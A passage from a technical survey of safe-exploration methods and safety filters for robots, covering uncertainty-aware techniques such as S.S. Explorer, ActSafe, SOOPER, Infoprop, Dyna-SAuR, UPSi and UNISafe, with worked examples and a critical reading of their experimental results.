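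Others accept a rule of thumb for β. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a fixed β was enough to keep exploration safe, and notes that a conservative guess can preserve safety at the expense of the task. Its own tests, described below, show that results can depend heavily on the guess.

### Reaching a state and returning from it

SafeOpt can switch from one setting to any other, but a rover has to drive to each place it measures. A safe location may be impossible to reach safely or impossible to leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduces SafeMDP, which admits a state only if the robot can reach it through safe states and has a safe way back.

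For example, there might be a ledge 1.2 m into the crater that the rover can roll down but not climb. Judged by the slope readings alone, the ground below the ledge would count as safe, up to 1.6 m. SafeMDP would exclude that ground until the rover found another way back up. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the safety function, the robot eventually explores everything it can safely reach without breaking the safety constraint. They demonstrated the method on digital terrain models, with a simulated rover exploring an unknown map.

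SafeMDP explores the whole reachable area, which wastes time if the robot only needs to reach a particular place. GoOSE, which the same three researchers introduced in 2019, accepts a target from another planner and explores only as much as it needs to find out whether the target is safe.

### Allowing for slips

SafeMDP and GoOSE plan as if each move ended where the robot intended, but a rover on sand may slide. S.S. Explorer, the method of Shinde and colleagues, extends GoOSE to moves with random outcomes. A state has to meet three conditions:

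- **Immediate safety.** The state itself is safe according to the pessimistic bound.
- **Safe return.** The robot can get back to the previous safe set from there, however it slips, without entering a state that might be unsafe.
- **Safe arrival.** Every state in which the robot might end up on its way there also meets the other two conditions.

To check for safe return, the method starts with all immediately safe states. It keeps a state only if some action there has a chance of leading back towards the previous safe set and no chance of leaving the states under consideration. Dropping one state may leave another without a way back, so the method repeats the check until it drops no more states.

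Shinde and colleagues tested this in simulation on a ground robot that had to cross a grid of about 6,500 cells to reach a goal while avoiding hazards such as craters and quicksand. Each move had only a 35% chance of going straight, and otherwise took the robot to one of the two diagonal cells ahead. On a path one cell wide between two hazards, the robot would therefore hit a hazard on 65% of its moves. S.S. Explorer would not enter such a path, but a planner that considers only the most likely outcome might.

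In 80 trials across 8 environments, S.S. Explorer reached the goal every time without a safety violation. GoOSE, modified to check the safety of its next intended cell, succeeded in 35% of trials and broke the safety limit in 65%. If the trials were independent, zero violations in 80 would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. S.S. Explorer was also given the exact probabilities of slipping, which a robot on unfamiliar ground would not have.

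The result was less clear when the robot could be anywhere, not just in discrete grid cells. Tracking sets of states is hard there, so the method drops the requirement that the robot be able to return safely. The next table covers 425 runs per method. The "relaxed" versions lower β by 1% whenever the robot finds nowhere new to go, down to a minimum of 1.45.

| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit | Neither |
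|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| GoOSE, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| S.S. Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| S.S. Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

Relaxing β let S.S. Explorer complete 77 more runs but led to 13 more violations. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a bound of 1.45 standard deviations fails at any single point about 7% of the time, so a robot that crosses many such points is likely to cross some that are unsafe. The extra runs could be worth the added risk for a warehouse robot that might knock over a box, but probably not for a Mars rover that nobody can recover.

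Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen parameters for the Gaussian process. Choosing too long a length scale amounts to assuming that the ground is smoother than it is. Fiedler and colleagues criticize this weakness, and here it caused violations even in simulation, where the researchers could tune the parameters.

S.S. Explorer can also treat the unknown behaviour of objects as a kind of slip. In another simulation, a robot arm had to push its way across a table of identical-looking containers, weighing between 0.25 and 5 kilograms, without tipping any of them past a set limit. The Gaussian process used the arm's position relative to each container, so earlier measurements stayed useful after a container had moved. In 55 trials, a version that ignored randomness reached the other side 20 times and broke the limit 28 times, while S.S. Explorer succeeded 45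 times with 2 violations. Making S.S. Explorer assume slightly more randomness eliminated the violations but reduced its successes to 42.

A real arm also used the method to push partly filled crisp tubes in two arrangements. It crossed the table both times without tipping a tube too far, while an arm that went straight for the goal knocked tubes over. This shows that the method runs on hardware, but two arrangements are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

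All these methods work only if the robot can measure a danger before it is too late, such as a slope getting steeper or a container starting to lean. They cannot protect a robot from a landmine unless it has a sensor that detects the mine from a distance.

### ActSafe

A list of safe positions or settings becomes unmanageable for a robot whose policy is a neural network with thousands of weights. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead defines safety for whole policies, using a learned dynamics model. Each unsafe event carries a penalty, such as 1 for a collision. A policy counts as safe if its expected total penalty over a run stays within a set limit under all the dynamics that are plausible given the data so far.

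From these policies, ActSafe picks the one whose run would pass through the most epistemic uncertainty under the plausible dynamics most favourable to exploration. It therefore evaluates each policy with two models, a pessimistic one for the cost and an optimistic one for the information. Data from the run then rule out some of the plausible dynamics, which lowers the worst-case costs and lets more policies qualify as safe. After a set number of runs, the robot stops exploring and learns its task.

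The ActSafe paper proves that, with high probability, every policy used in learning stays within the budget and the final policy is close to the best one the robot can reach safely. The budget applies to the expected cost, so a budget of 0.1 with a cost of 1 per collision would allow an average of one collision in every ten runs. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, smooth dynamics and costs, and a limit on the norm of the dynamics. Fiedler and colleagues criticize this last kind of assumption. The number of exploratory runs the theorem requires grows at least with the sixth power of run length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of runs by 64 or more.

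One experiment isolated the effect of pessimism by comparing ActSafe with OPAX and with a version of ActSafe that planned with the mean prediction and ignored uncertainty. ActSafe used a Gaussian process as its dynamics model, and the two simulated tasks were swinging a pendulum upright and doing the same with a pole on a cart. Over ten runs of learning, ActSafe incurred no safety costs, while the other two did. On the pendulum, both ActSafe and OPAX covered the possible states well, but only ActSafe stayed inside the safety limits. This caution left it with a lower final reward than the others.

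For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of world models, and the theorem no longer strictly applies. A network with random weights also can't predict what is safe, so the experiments began with 200,000 steps of data collection, less than 5% of the total, in which unsafe events did not count. After that, ActSafe broke the constraints much less than the methods it was compared with, although one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. On three tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the goal, ActSafe did far better than a version that did not seek uncertainty, and broke the constraint once. All of these experiments were in simulation. On a real robot, an engineer would have to find a safe way to collect the first 200,000 steps, for example under close supervision or in a simulator.

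### SOOPER

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a cautious policy that engineers have trained in a simulator or on existing data. The robot tries out a new policy but can hand control back to the cautious one at any time. Before each step, it adds up

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come.

The estimate assumes the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy for the rest of the run. It adds a penalty wherever the dynamics model is uncertain, so the robot doesn't have to search for the worst plausible dynamics. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

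Suppose the budget is 1.0 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 0.4. It can take an action with an estimated future cost of 0.5, for a total of 0.9, but not one with an estimated future cost of 0.7. If more data later reduce the uncertainty penalty enough to lower that 0.7 to 0.5, the robot can take that action too.

The new policy trains on rollouts of the learned model. A rollout ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid a handover whenever it can safely earn more by itself. An added reward for epistemic uncertainty encourages exploration. Because the robot explores while learning its task, it avoids the long period of doing nothing useful that ActSafe has.

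On five simulated tasks, the researchers trained cautious policies with one set of dynamics and continued the training with another. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout on all five tasks, and performed at least about as well as any of the three comparison methods that also did so.

SOOPER was then trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy by the end of training and satisfied the safety constraint throughout.

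This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the delays in the car's steering and position measurements were real and the simulator did not match them exactly. But the test used one small car on one course, where hitting a tyre does little harm. The constraint limits the expected total cost, so the car could have touched a tyre and still satisfied it. The guarantee also requires that the cautious policy is safe on the real car and that the dynamics model's uncertainty estimates are right. SOOPER gets these estimates from an ensemble, whose members can all make the same error.

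### Seeking uncertain states in simulation

A humanoid robot poses a harder problem, because it is never far from falling. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The monitor predicts whether a balancing policy could still bring the robot back to a stable standing position within three seconds. If it could not, or if the prediction is too uncertain, the robot stops what it was doing and switches to the balancing policy.

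To learn where recovery becomes impossible, the monitor needs examples from close to that limit, which normal walking rarely provides. Feng and colleagues therefore train an explorer that pushes the robot towards uncertain states. The explorer avoids a state only if the monitor predicts that recovery will fail there and is also confident in that prediction. This reverses the rule of SafeOpt and its descendants for uncertain states:

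| State | Exploring with a safe set | Humanoid explorer | Humanoid in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently safe | May enter | May enter, but learns little | Continues its task |
| Uncertain | Stays out | Seeks it | Switches to balancing |
| Confidently unsafe | Stays out | Stays out | Switches to balancing |

All the exploration takes place in a simulator, so falls do no damage. The explorer avoids states confidently predicted to be unsafe because more examples of predictable falls would not improve the monitor. It can shift the robot's hip joints and push its torso with a force of up to 50 newtons. The balancing policy then tries to recover from each new state the explorer finds, and the result goes into the training data.

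The method needs simulation because a real G1 would break long before it had fallen often enough for training. Training also repeats the recovery 32 times from the same state to estimate the average outcome, and nobody could put a real robot back into exactly the same stumble that many times. The 30 rounds of exploring and retraining took about six hours in total.

Feng and colleagues first compared their explorer with random actions on simpler simulated systems. For a car that moves at a fixed speed and can only steer, the explorer produced a monitor that confidently covered 66% of the recoverable states, compared with 27% for random actions and 41% for random actions with a constant bias. Coverage rose to 92% when the explorer could also push the car sideways, so what the robot learns depends on which disturbances the engineer lets the explorer use.

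For the humanoid, the monitor was tested on states that followed a one-second push of 100 newtons. Over the 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states that it classified correctly rose from 67% to 89%, and from 43% to 87% in the hardest group. Of the states it classified as recoverable, 94% were in fact recoverable.

A later experiment tested the monitor on a simulated walking robot that received sudden pushes, with 4,096 trials at each level of severity. At the most severe level, the monitor reduced falls from 12.2% to 8.9% with a normal walking policy. With a policy subject to heavy sensor noise and blackouts, it reduced falls from 47.8% to 20.8%, but the balancing policy took over in 95% of those trials. The monitor raised no false alarms when the robot walked undisturbed under the normal policy.

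Once the robot is in use, the monitor treats uncertain states as unrecoverable, like the filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. The earlier exploration leaves fewer harmless states uncertain, so this caution interrupts the robot's work less often.

The monitor also ran on a real G1 without further training, but Feng and colleagues present this only as a demonstration and report no failure rates. They varied friction, body mass and other properties in the simulator, and assume the real robot falls within the range they covered. Exploration inside the simulator cannot test that assumption. If the real floor or motors behave in a way the simulator never reproduces, the monitor may assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

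## Restricting a learned dynamics model to the region its data cover

The humanoid's monitor learned in a simulator that engineers had written, so any error in the simulator can carry over to the monitor. A robot can instead learn a dynamics model from its own records and train its policy on rollouts of that model. In these methods, called Dyna-style after an algorithm from 1991, the robot collects some data, uses the model to generate much more simulated experience, and trains a policy on it. The robot then tries the policy out and collects more data. The methods below are for robots that measure their state directly, as joint angles and speeds. Models that predict from camera images behave differently and need separate treatment.

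### Model exploitation

Training a policy in a learned model tends to favour actions whose reward the model overestimates, a problem called model exploitation. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward is enough to cause it. Suppose 100 policies would each receive a reward of 10 on the real robot, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average. With 10,000 policies, it will be nearly 13.9. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it repeatedly adjusts the policy towards actions the model overrates.

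Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a limit on the damage. The real reward is at least the predicted reward minus a quantity C, which is proportional to

Σₜ γᵗ (t + 1) ε.

Here ε is the model's worst one-step error in the region where the policy uses it, measured as the largest difference between any outcome's probability under the model and its probability on the real robot. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The factor t + 1 appears because each prediction also carries the errors of all earlier steps.

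Without discounting, the sum is 55ε for a 10-step rollout and 5,050ε for a 100-step one. Engineers therefore often keep rollouts short, but a policy trained this way can be short-sighted. For example, a car trained on half-second rollouts may not learn to brake before a corner. The alternative is to use the model only where ε is small. For a 100-step rollout to have the same limit as a 10-step one, ε has to be about 92 times smaller.

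### The certain region and the older penalty

Engineers cannot calculate ε directly, because that would require knowing the real dynamics. They use epistemic uncertainty u as a substitute, usually measured by ensemble disagreement. The certain region contains the states s and actions a for which this uncertainty is below a threshold κ:

E = {(s, a) : u(s, a) < κ}

A car travelling at 20 km/h may be inside the region the data cover when it drives straight, but outside it when its wheels are turned sharply. The region where the model is certain also differs from the safe set, since a robot can be certain about a danger, such as a cliff that a rover has already mapped.

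MOPO (2020) penalizes uncertain predictions but keeps them in its rollouts. Suppose it subtracts five times the uncertainty from the reward, and the uncertainty in an unfamiliar place is 1.04, so the penalty is 5.2. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there, the penalized reward is still 14.8, and training will favor that place over a familiar one that earns 10. A larger multiple would prevent this but would also steer the policy away from places where the model is only slightly uncertain.

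Ending a rollout when it reaches the edge of the region where the model's uncertainty is low discards the uncertain prediction, however large its reward, and prevents later predictions from building on it. Unlike a penalty, however, this doesn't by itself give the policy a reason to stay near the data. That limitation matters less if the robot can collect more data and correct the model.

### How Infoprop generates a rollout

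Small errors still add up inside the certain region. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present Infoprop, a way of generating rollouts that limits this build-up. Most earlier methods pick a random member of a probabilistic ensemble at each step and draw the next state from its prediction. This treats disagreement between the members as randomness in the world, so the rollouts scatter more widely than the real robot would. Infoprop works as follows:

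1. **Fuse the predictions.** The fused mean is an average of the members' means, with less weight on members that predict more noise. The fused variance is the inverse of the average of 1/σ². Five independent sensors would justify a variance about five times smaller, but the members all estimate the same noise, so the fused variance stays at roughly their level.
2. **Measure the disagreement.** The epistemic variance is the average squared distance between the members' means and the fused mean.
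3. **Correct a sample.** Infoprop draws a next state from a random member and moves it towards the fused mean. It keeps only a fraction K of the distance, where K is the fused variance divided by the sum of the fused and epistemic variances. It then adds noise with a variance of (1 − K) times the fused variance. Over many samples, the total scatter equals the fused variance.
4. **Count the information lost.** The entropy of the added noise measures how unsure the model is about which real state the sample corresponds to.
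5. **Decide whether to stop.** The rollout ends if the loss in a single step exceeds one limit, which means that it has left the certain region, or if the sum of the losses exceeds another.

The table applies this to the five models that predicted a robot's position in a corridor, assuming all five predict the same noise. It rounds positions to the nearest centimetre to give the entropy in bits.

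| Place | Fused variance | Epistemic variance | K | Variance of added noise | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.91 | 0.0036 | 4.6 bits |
| Unfamiliar | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.0385 | 6.3 bits |
| Familiar but noisy | 1.04 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.0040 | 4.7 bits |

With a limit of 5 bits per step, the rollout would continue in both familiar places and stop in the unfamiliar one. With a total limit of 100 bits, it could run for 21 steps in the familiar place.

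The stopping rule is essential because fusion makes predictions look precise even where the model lacks data. In the unfamiliar place, one model predicts 2.4 metres, but Infoprop moves that sample to 1.05 metres, close to the fused mean of 1.0. The resulting predictions scatter as narrowly as in the familiar place, although the five models' own predictions differ by metres.

The entropy score stays low wherever the models predict very little noise, even if they disagree, because the variance of the added noise can never exceed the fused variance. If the five models disagreed just as much but predicted a noise variance of only 0.001, the loss would be 3.7 bits and the rollout would continue. An engineer working with a nearly noise-free robot should therefore also check the disagreement directly.

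Infoprop sets its limits from the current model's training data. This probably makes them strict, but unlike conformal prediction, Infoprop does not provide a bound on the error rate.

### Learning to race on the Mini Wheelbot

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, used Infoprop to train a real robot, the Mini Wheelbot, without a hand-written simulator. This small unicycle robot has to keep balancing, and it can turn only indirectly, through gyroscopic effects and its wheel's contact with the ground. According to *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), classic linear control methods cannot handle this turning.

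The robot had to drive around a fixed track as fast as possible. Its policy received the robot's state and the relative positions of the next 30 points on the track, and set the motor torques directly. The ensemble only had to learn how the robot moves, because the software could calculate the relative positions of the track points from the robot's predicted position. Training began with one minute of data from a person driving the robot with a joystick through an existing controller. The robot then alternated between driving and sending the data it recorded to a computing cluster, which retrained the model and the policy.

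The robot completed its first lap after 6 minutes of real driving and reached its best performance after 11. The comparison was with the joystick-driven controller, a fast approximation of model predictive control, which uses a model to plan several steps ahead and replans at every step.

| Controller | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate model predictive control | 0.15 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
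| Policy trained with Infoprop | 0.50 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The trained policy took fast corners by letting the wheel slip in a controlled way, which would be hard to reproduce in a physics simulator. This suggests that the model was accurate enough for the policy to learn a difficult manoeuvre from very little data.

The speed comparison is less impressive because the older controller was not designed for racing on this track. Subhasish and colleagues also describe only one training run and do not compare it with a run without the uncertainty limits, so the experiment cannot show how much the limits contributed. Nor is the experiment evidence of safe exploration. The policy received a penalty for crashing or leaving the track, but no filter prevented it from doing either, and the paper does not report the number of crashes.

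### Dyna-SAuR

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* adds a safety filter to this approach. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, treats leaving the region where the model is certain as a failure, just like falling over. The filter has to act well before a failure happens, because failure can become unavoidable earlier. For example, a car whose engine is too weak to climb back up a slope may not have crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing.

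At each state, the filter divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the closest allowed one. For a cart that can push with any force from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the filter outputs a number u. Its sign gives the direction to favour, and its size sets how strict the filter is. With u = 0.25 the cart may use any force from −0.5 to 1, and with u = 0.75 only a force from 0.5 to 1. With several motors, u is a list of numbers, and a flat surface in the space of actions separates the allowed actions from the forbidden ones.

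The filter learns entirely in Infoprop rollouts. The reward is 1 for each step that is both safe and inside the certain region, and −100 for any other step. A penalty on the size of u discourages needless strictness. Reaching the limit on total information loss ends a rollout but does not count as a failure.

Once the filter is ready, the control policy trains with it in place, both in the model and on the robot. New data expand the region where model uncertainty is low, so the next filter can be less restrictive. Each round takes 40,000 steps on the robot, and both the filter and the policy are trained from scratch each time.

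The paper tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each:

- **CartPole.** A cart has to balance a pole while moving quickly to a goal near the end of its track. It fails if it leaves the track or the pole tilts more than 24 degrees.
- **Walker.** A two-legged robot with 17 state variables and 6 motors has to walk. It fails if its torso tilts more than 52 degrees or its height leaves a set range.

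The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, which limits failures only on average; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by interacting with a simulator; and Infoprop without a filter. Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any of them. On CartPole, it earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL, and on Walker it earned about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. Infoprop without a filter earned the most reward on both tasks.

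On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed, so at most ten times in total. One extra failure per run could halve a ratio computed from so few failures. For Walker, the paper plots the failures on a logarithmic scale.

These counts exclude the initial data, which were collected without safety constraints. The initial data took 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, or about 22 hours for Walker at 50 steps a second. The baselines got the same number of steps before counting began, so the comparison is fair, but the counts greatly understate what a real robot might suffer. A stabilizing controller produced the initial data, with added noise and every second action replaced by a random one. Collecting data this way could easily damage a real walking robot. The paper notes that logs from any other controller could be used instead, but they would need to cover the possible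 actions about as densely.

The certain region also grew less on Walker than on CartPole, and Walker's performance stagnated. The paper lists exploration in such large state spaces as a limitation. The filter has no formal safety guarantee on either task because it is a trained network.

### UPSi

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, describe a filter called UPSi that checks each proposed action by searching for a safe plan that starts with it. If there is none, UPSi looks for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one.

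The check relies on reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state the robot could be in after a given number of steps, for any noise within its bounds. UPSi encloses each set in an ellipsoid around the planned path. Suppose a robot plans to stop 60 centimetres from a wall after five steps, and noise can shift it by up to 10 centimetres per step. Noise alone could put it 50 centimetres off course, which is still safe. UPSi also allows for the error from approximating curved dynamics with straight lines. If that adds 3 centimetres per step, the total is 65 centimetres and UPSi rejects the plan.

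Every reachable set has to satisfy the safety limits and stay inside the region where the model is certain. The last set also has to lie in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. UPSi measures certainty by averaging K over the state variables. In the corridor, a minimum of 0.5 would include both familiar places and exclude the unfamiliar one. K also falls to about 0.001 in the nearly noise-free case that the entropy score missed. But because K is a ratio, a fixed minimum allows larger disagreements where the noise is large.

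UPSi has two main proofs. One shows that the ellipsoids contain every state the real robot could reach. The other shows that if UPSi has a safe plan at the start, it will always have one later. Between them they assume, among other things, that:

- the noise is bounded, and the model never underestimates it inside the certain region;
- the model has no systematic error there;
- the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how sharply they curve;
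- the robot starts with a controller that already keeps it safe;
- the certain region never shrinks.

The smoothness assumption excludes the impact of a foot on the floor, so the proofs would not cover Walker.

In Frauenknecht and colleagues' test on a simulated cart and pole, all 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids. They supplied the noise bound and curvature limits, which engineers often do not know. The version they used as a filter during training omits the allowance for curvature and makes other simplifications, and they acknowledge that these changes break the guarantees. If this filter finds no valid plan, it uses a backup scheme and relaxes its constraints.

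| | Dyna-SAuR | UPSi as proved | UPSi as tested in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal safety guarantee | No | Yes, if the assumptions hold | No |
| Heaviest computation | Training the filter | Planning at every step | Planning at every step |
| Largest simulated system | Walker: 17 state variables, 6 actions | Cart and pole: 4 state variables, 1 action | Drone: 12 state variables, 4 actions |

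The simplified version filtered actions for a simulated pendulum, cart-pole, and drone, with eight random seeds each. It violated the constraints less often than XMPSC, an earlier predictive filter that also uses an ensemble but does not check the model's uncertainty. The gap was larger for the cart-pole and the drone than for the pendulum. UPSi earned about as much reward as training without a filter. It has not run on hardware, and solving the planning problem is still too slow for real-time use.

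### When low disagreement does not mean low error

Infoprop, Dyna-SAuR and UPSi assume that the model is accurate wherever its members agree. The Dyna-SAuR paper checked this on CartPole for the models from the first five rounds of a training run. It compared their predictions with the simulator's on two grids of 81 by 81 states, with 32 actions at each state. Every tested state-action pair inside the certain region had a one-step error below 0.01. The model was also accurate well beyond the region, so the threshold was cautious.

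This is good evidence for that task, but CartPole is smooth and has only four state variables, and the ensemble had seven networks with four layers each. One grid varied the cart's position and speed with the pole upright and still, while the other varied the pole's angle and speed with the cart still at the centre. The check therefore left out states where the cart moves fast while the pole tilts, which the task requires. The paper reports no such check for Walker.

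A model that is too simple can break the assumption even with plenty of data. Suppose a robot brakes at 2 m/s², so its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by four. An engineer fits five straight lines to bootstrap samples of 10,000 records, spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 2 m/s. The lines differ by only a few millimetres, so all these speeds lie inside the certain region. But at 2 m/s the lines predict a stopping distance of 83 centimetres, while the robot needs 100. A policy rewarded for driving fast and stopping just short of a wall would learn to hit it. More records would bring the lines closer together without reducing the error.

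Neural networks can fit this curve easily, but they can fail in the same way on sharper changes. To check for this, an engineer can train a larger ensemble and compare the errors of both on held-out records from inside the certain region. If the larger ensemble's errors are clearly lower, the original was too small.

Biased data are harder to detect. Suppose the networks can fit the curve, but the robot collected its records without a load, and load is not an input to the model. A heavy load halves the robot's braking force per kilogram, so it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s. All the networks still predict 1 metre. Held-out records from the same unloaded runs match this prediction, so the error would show up only in runs with a load.

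The Mini Wheelbot's model trains on states estimated by the robot's onboard software, so it could have learned a sensor error, like the corridor robot with the faulty wheel sensor. Comparing its predictions with later estimates would not reveal the error, but comparing them with an independent measurement, such as one from an external camera, might.

UPSi keeps adding states to its terminal set and relies on old plans remaining valid, an assumption that wear undermines over time. If the brakes weaken, some of those states may no longer be safe, but the networks still agree about them because they were trained on the old records. Once the engineer knows about the wear, removing those records and rebuilding the terminal set would help.

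While it works, a robot can look for all of these errors except sensor errors by comparing predictions with measurements, as Cao and Bansal's filter does. If prediction errors are repeatedly larger than the predicted noise in part of the region where the model is certain, engineers can exclude that part until they find the cause. They should also watch for predicted noise that is larger than the known sensor noise, because the excess may be a systematic error.

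## Filtering unsafe actions when the robot predicts from camera images

A robot arm that pulls a block out of a stack can measure its own joint angles, but it has to infer the position and tilt of the blocks from camera images. Its safety filter therefore needs a world model to predict where a proposed action would lead. Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, uses such a model and also accounts for the possibility that its predictions can be wrong.

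### A predicted car that vanishes from danger

Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated car that moves at a fixed speed and can only steer. It has to stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle. They trained a world model on images of the scene, but the car never entered the rectangle in any of the training runs. When they gave the model a sequence of actions that would take the car into the rectangle, the predicted car disappeared from the rectangle and reappeared in a safe place.

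The model had learned to produce latent states like those in its training data, and it did so here even though the real situation was unlike any of them. A filter that evaluated actions only by their predicted outcomes would let the car drive into the rectangle. Checking whether the predicted state looks unfamiliar would not help much either, because that state is familiar even though the transition (the combination of the current state and the action) is not.

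### How UNISafe decides

UNISafe therefore scores transitions with a separate ensemble of five networks (ten for the car), each of which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The score u is the Jensen-Rényi divergence between these predictions, a measure Kim and colleagues used to guide exploration. Training several small networks takes much less computation than training several copies of the whole world model.

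Two things count as a failure: a state that a classifier recognises as a failure from labelled examples, and a transition whose score exceeds a threshold ε, set by conformal prediction. UNISafe combines them in one safety margin:

m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here ℓ(z), the classifier's output for the latent state z, is positive for safe states and negative for failures, and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the transition is too uncertain.

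Like Dyna-SAuR's filter, UNISafe has to act before failure becomes unavoidable, for example before a block tips past its balance point. Reachability analysis finds the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. It works backwards from failures, whereas UPSi's reachable sets work forwards from a plan. Each state gets a value

V(z) = min{m, maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the state that follows action a. The value is the lowest margin that the robot will meet if it chooses its actions as well as it can. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable.

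Suppose the current margin is 0.8 and the car can steer left or right.

| Direction | Margins that follow | Sum | Worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5, −0.2, 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Right | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the margins were rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning would add them up and rate the two directions equally. Reachability analysis scores each direction only by its margin at the worst moment, so it picks the right turn and gives the current state a value of 0.2.

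The latent state for the robot arm contains more than 1,000 numbers, far too many to calculate the value exactly, so UNISafe trains a network to approximate it. UNISafe also trains a fallback policy to choose the action with the highest value. The network and the policy learn entirely from rollouts of the world model, which last up to 30 steps for the arm.

Once the robot is in use, the filter allows an action only if its uncertainty score is below the threshold and the value of the predicted next state is above a small margin. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. If the fallback's action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks a person for help. In a demonstration with wooden blocks, the arm carried on after the researchers changed the colour of one block but halted after they changed the scene more drastically.

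### Testing the threshold on the car

For one test, Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 safe runs that never entered the danger area. They knew the car's exact dynamics, so they could calculate which states were really safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares in the table.

| Score | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
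| Divergence, calibrated threshold | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |
| Divergence, threshold raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% | 0.71 |
| Divergence, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliarity of state and action | 98% | 87% | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliarity of state alone | 99% | 56% | 0.77 |

Raising the threshold was far more harmful than lowering it by the same amount, because more than half of the unsafe states then passed as safe. The last row confirms that a filter that checks only predicted states misses much of the danger.

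In another test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the researchers varied the number of failures in the training data. They started with 1,000 runs by an expert controller that always avoided the obstacle, then added runs with random steering, some of which hit it. With no random runs, a filter that ignored uncertainty had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 0.84. With 50 random runs, the figures were 0.84 and 0.93, and with 500, both filters reached 0.97. The uncertainty score therefore helped most when the data contained few failures, as data from real robots usually does.

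In the car tests, UNISafe had an advantage that a real robot would not have. The area outside the map was safe but unfamiliar, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there during training.

### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter supervised the same policy from 1,000 random starts. The world model had trained on 3,000 runs, which included failures.

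| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Blind to uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures of the unfiltered policy. Compared with the filter that ignored uncertainty, it cut failures by ten points but raised safe successes by only four, because many of the runs it kept from failing did not complete the task.

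The paper says that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but in its results the variant using total uncertainty failed less often. The gap is two percentage points, which could be chance with 1,000 starts each. The variant also left 28% of runs unfinished, against 8% for UNISafe, and that difference is too large to be chance. "Total uncertainty" is a confusing name for the variant's score, which is the variance of the mean predictions of networks that do not estimate noise. UNISafe uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which measures disagreement relative to the noise that the networks predict, and this probably explains why it left fewer runs unfinished.

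A filter built on a faulty model can increase failures. When the arm used a policy trained to imitate successful runs, the filter that ignored uncertainty raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered it to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished. Penalising uncertainty during training, as MOPO does, did not remove the need for a filter. A policy trained that way failed in 63% of runs without a filter and in 26% with UNISafe, which left a third of runs unfinished.

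In the hardware experiment, a robot had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 runs, 90 of them failures. They then replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty, even though they had set that filter to intervene at a higher safety value.

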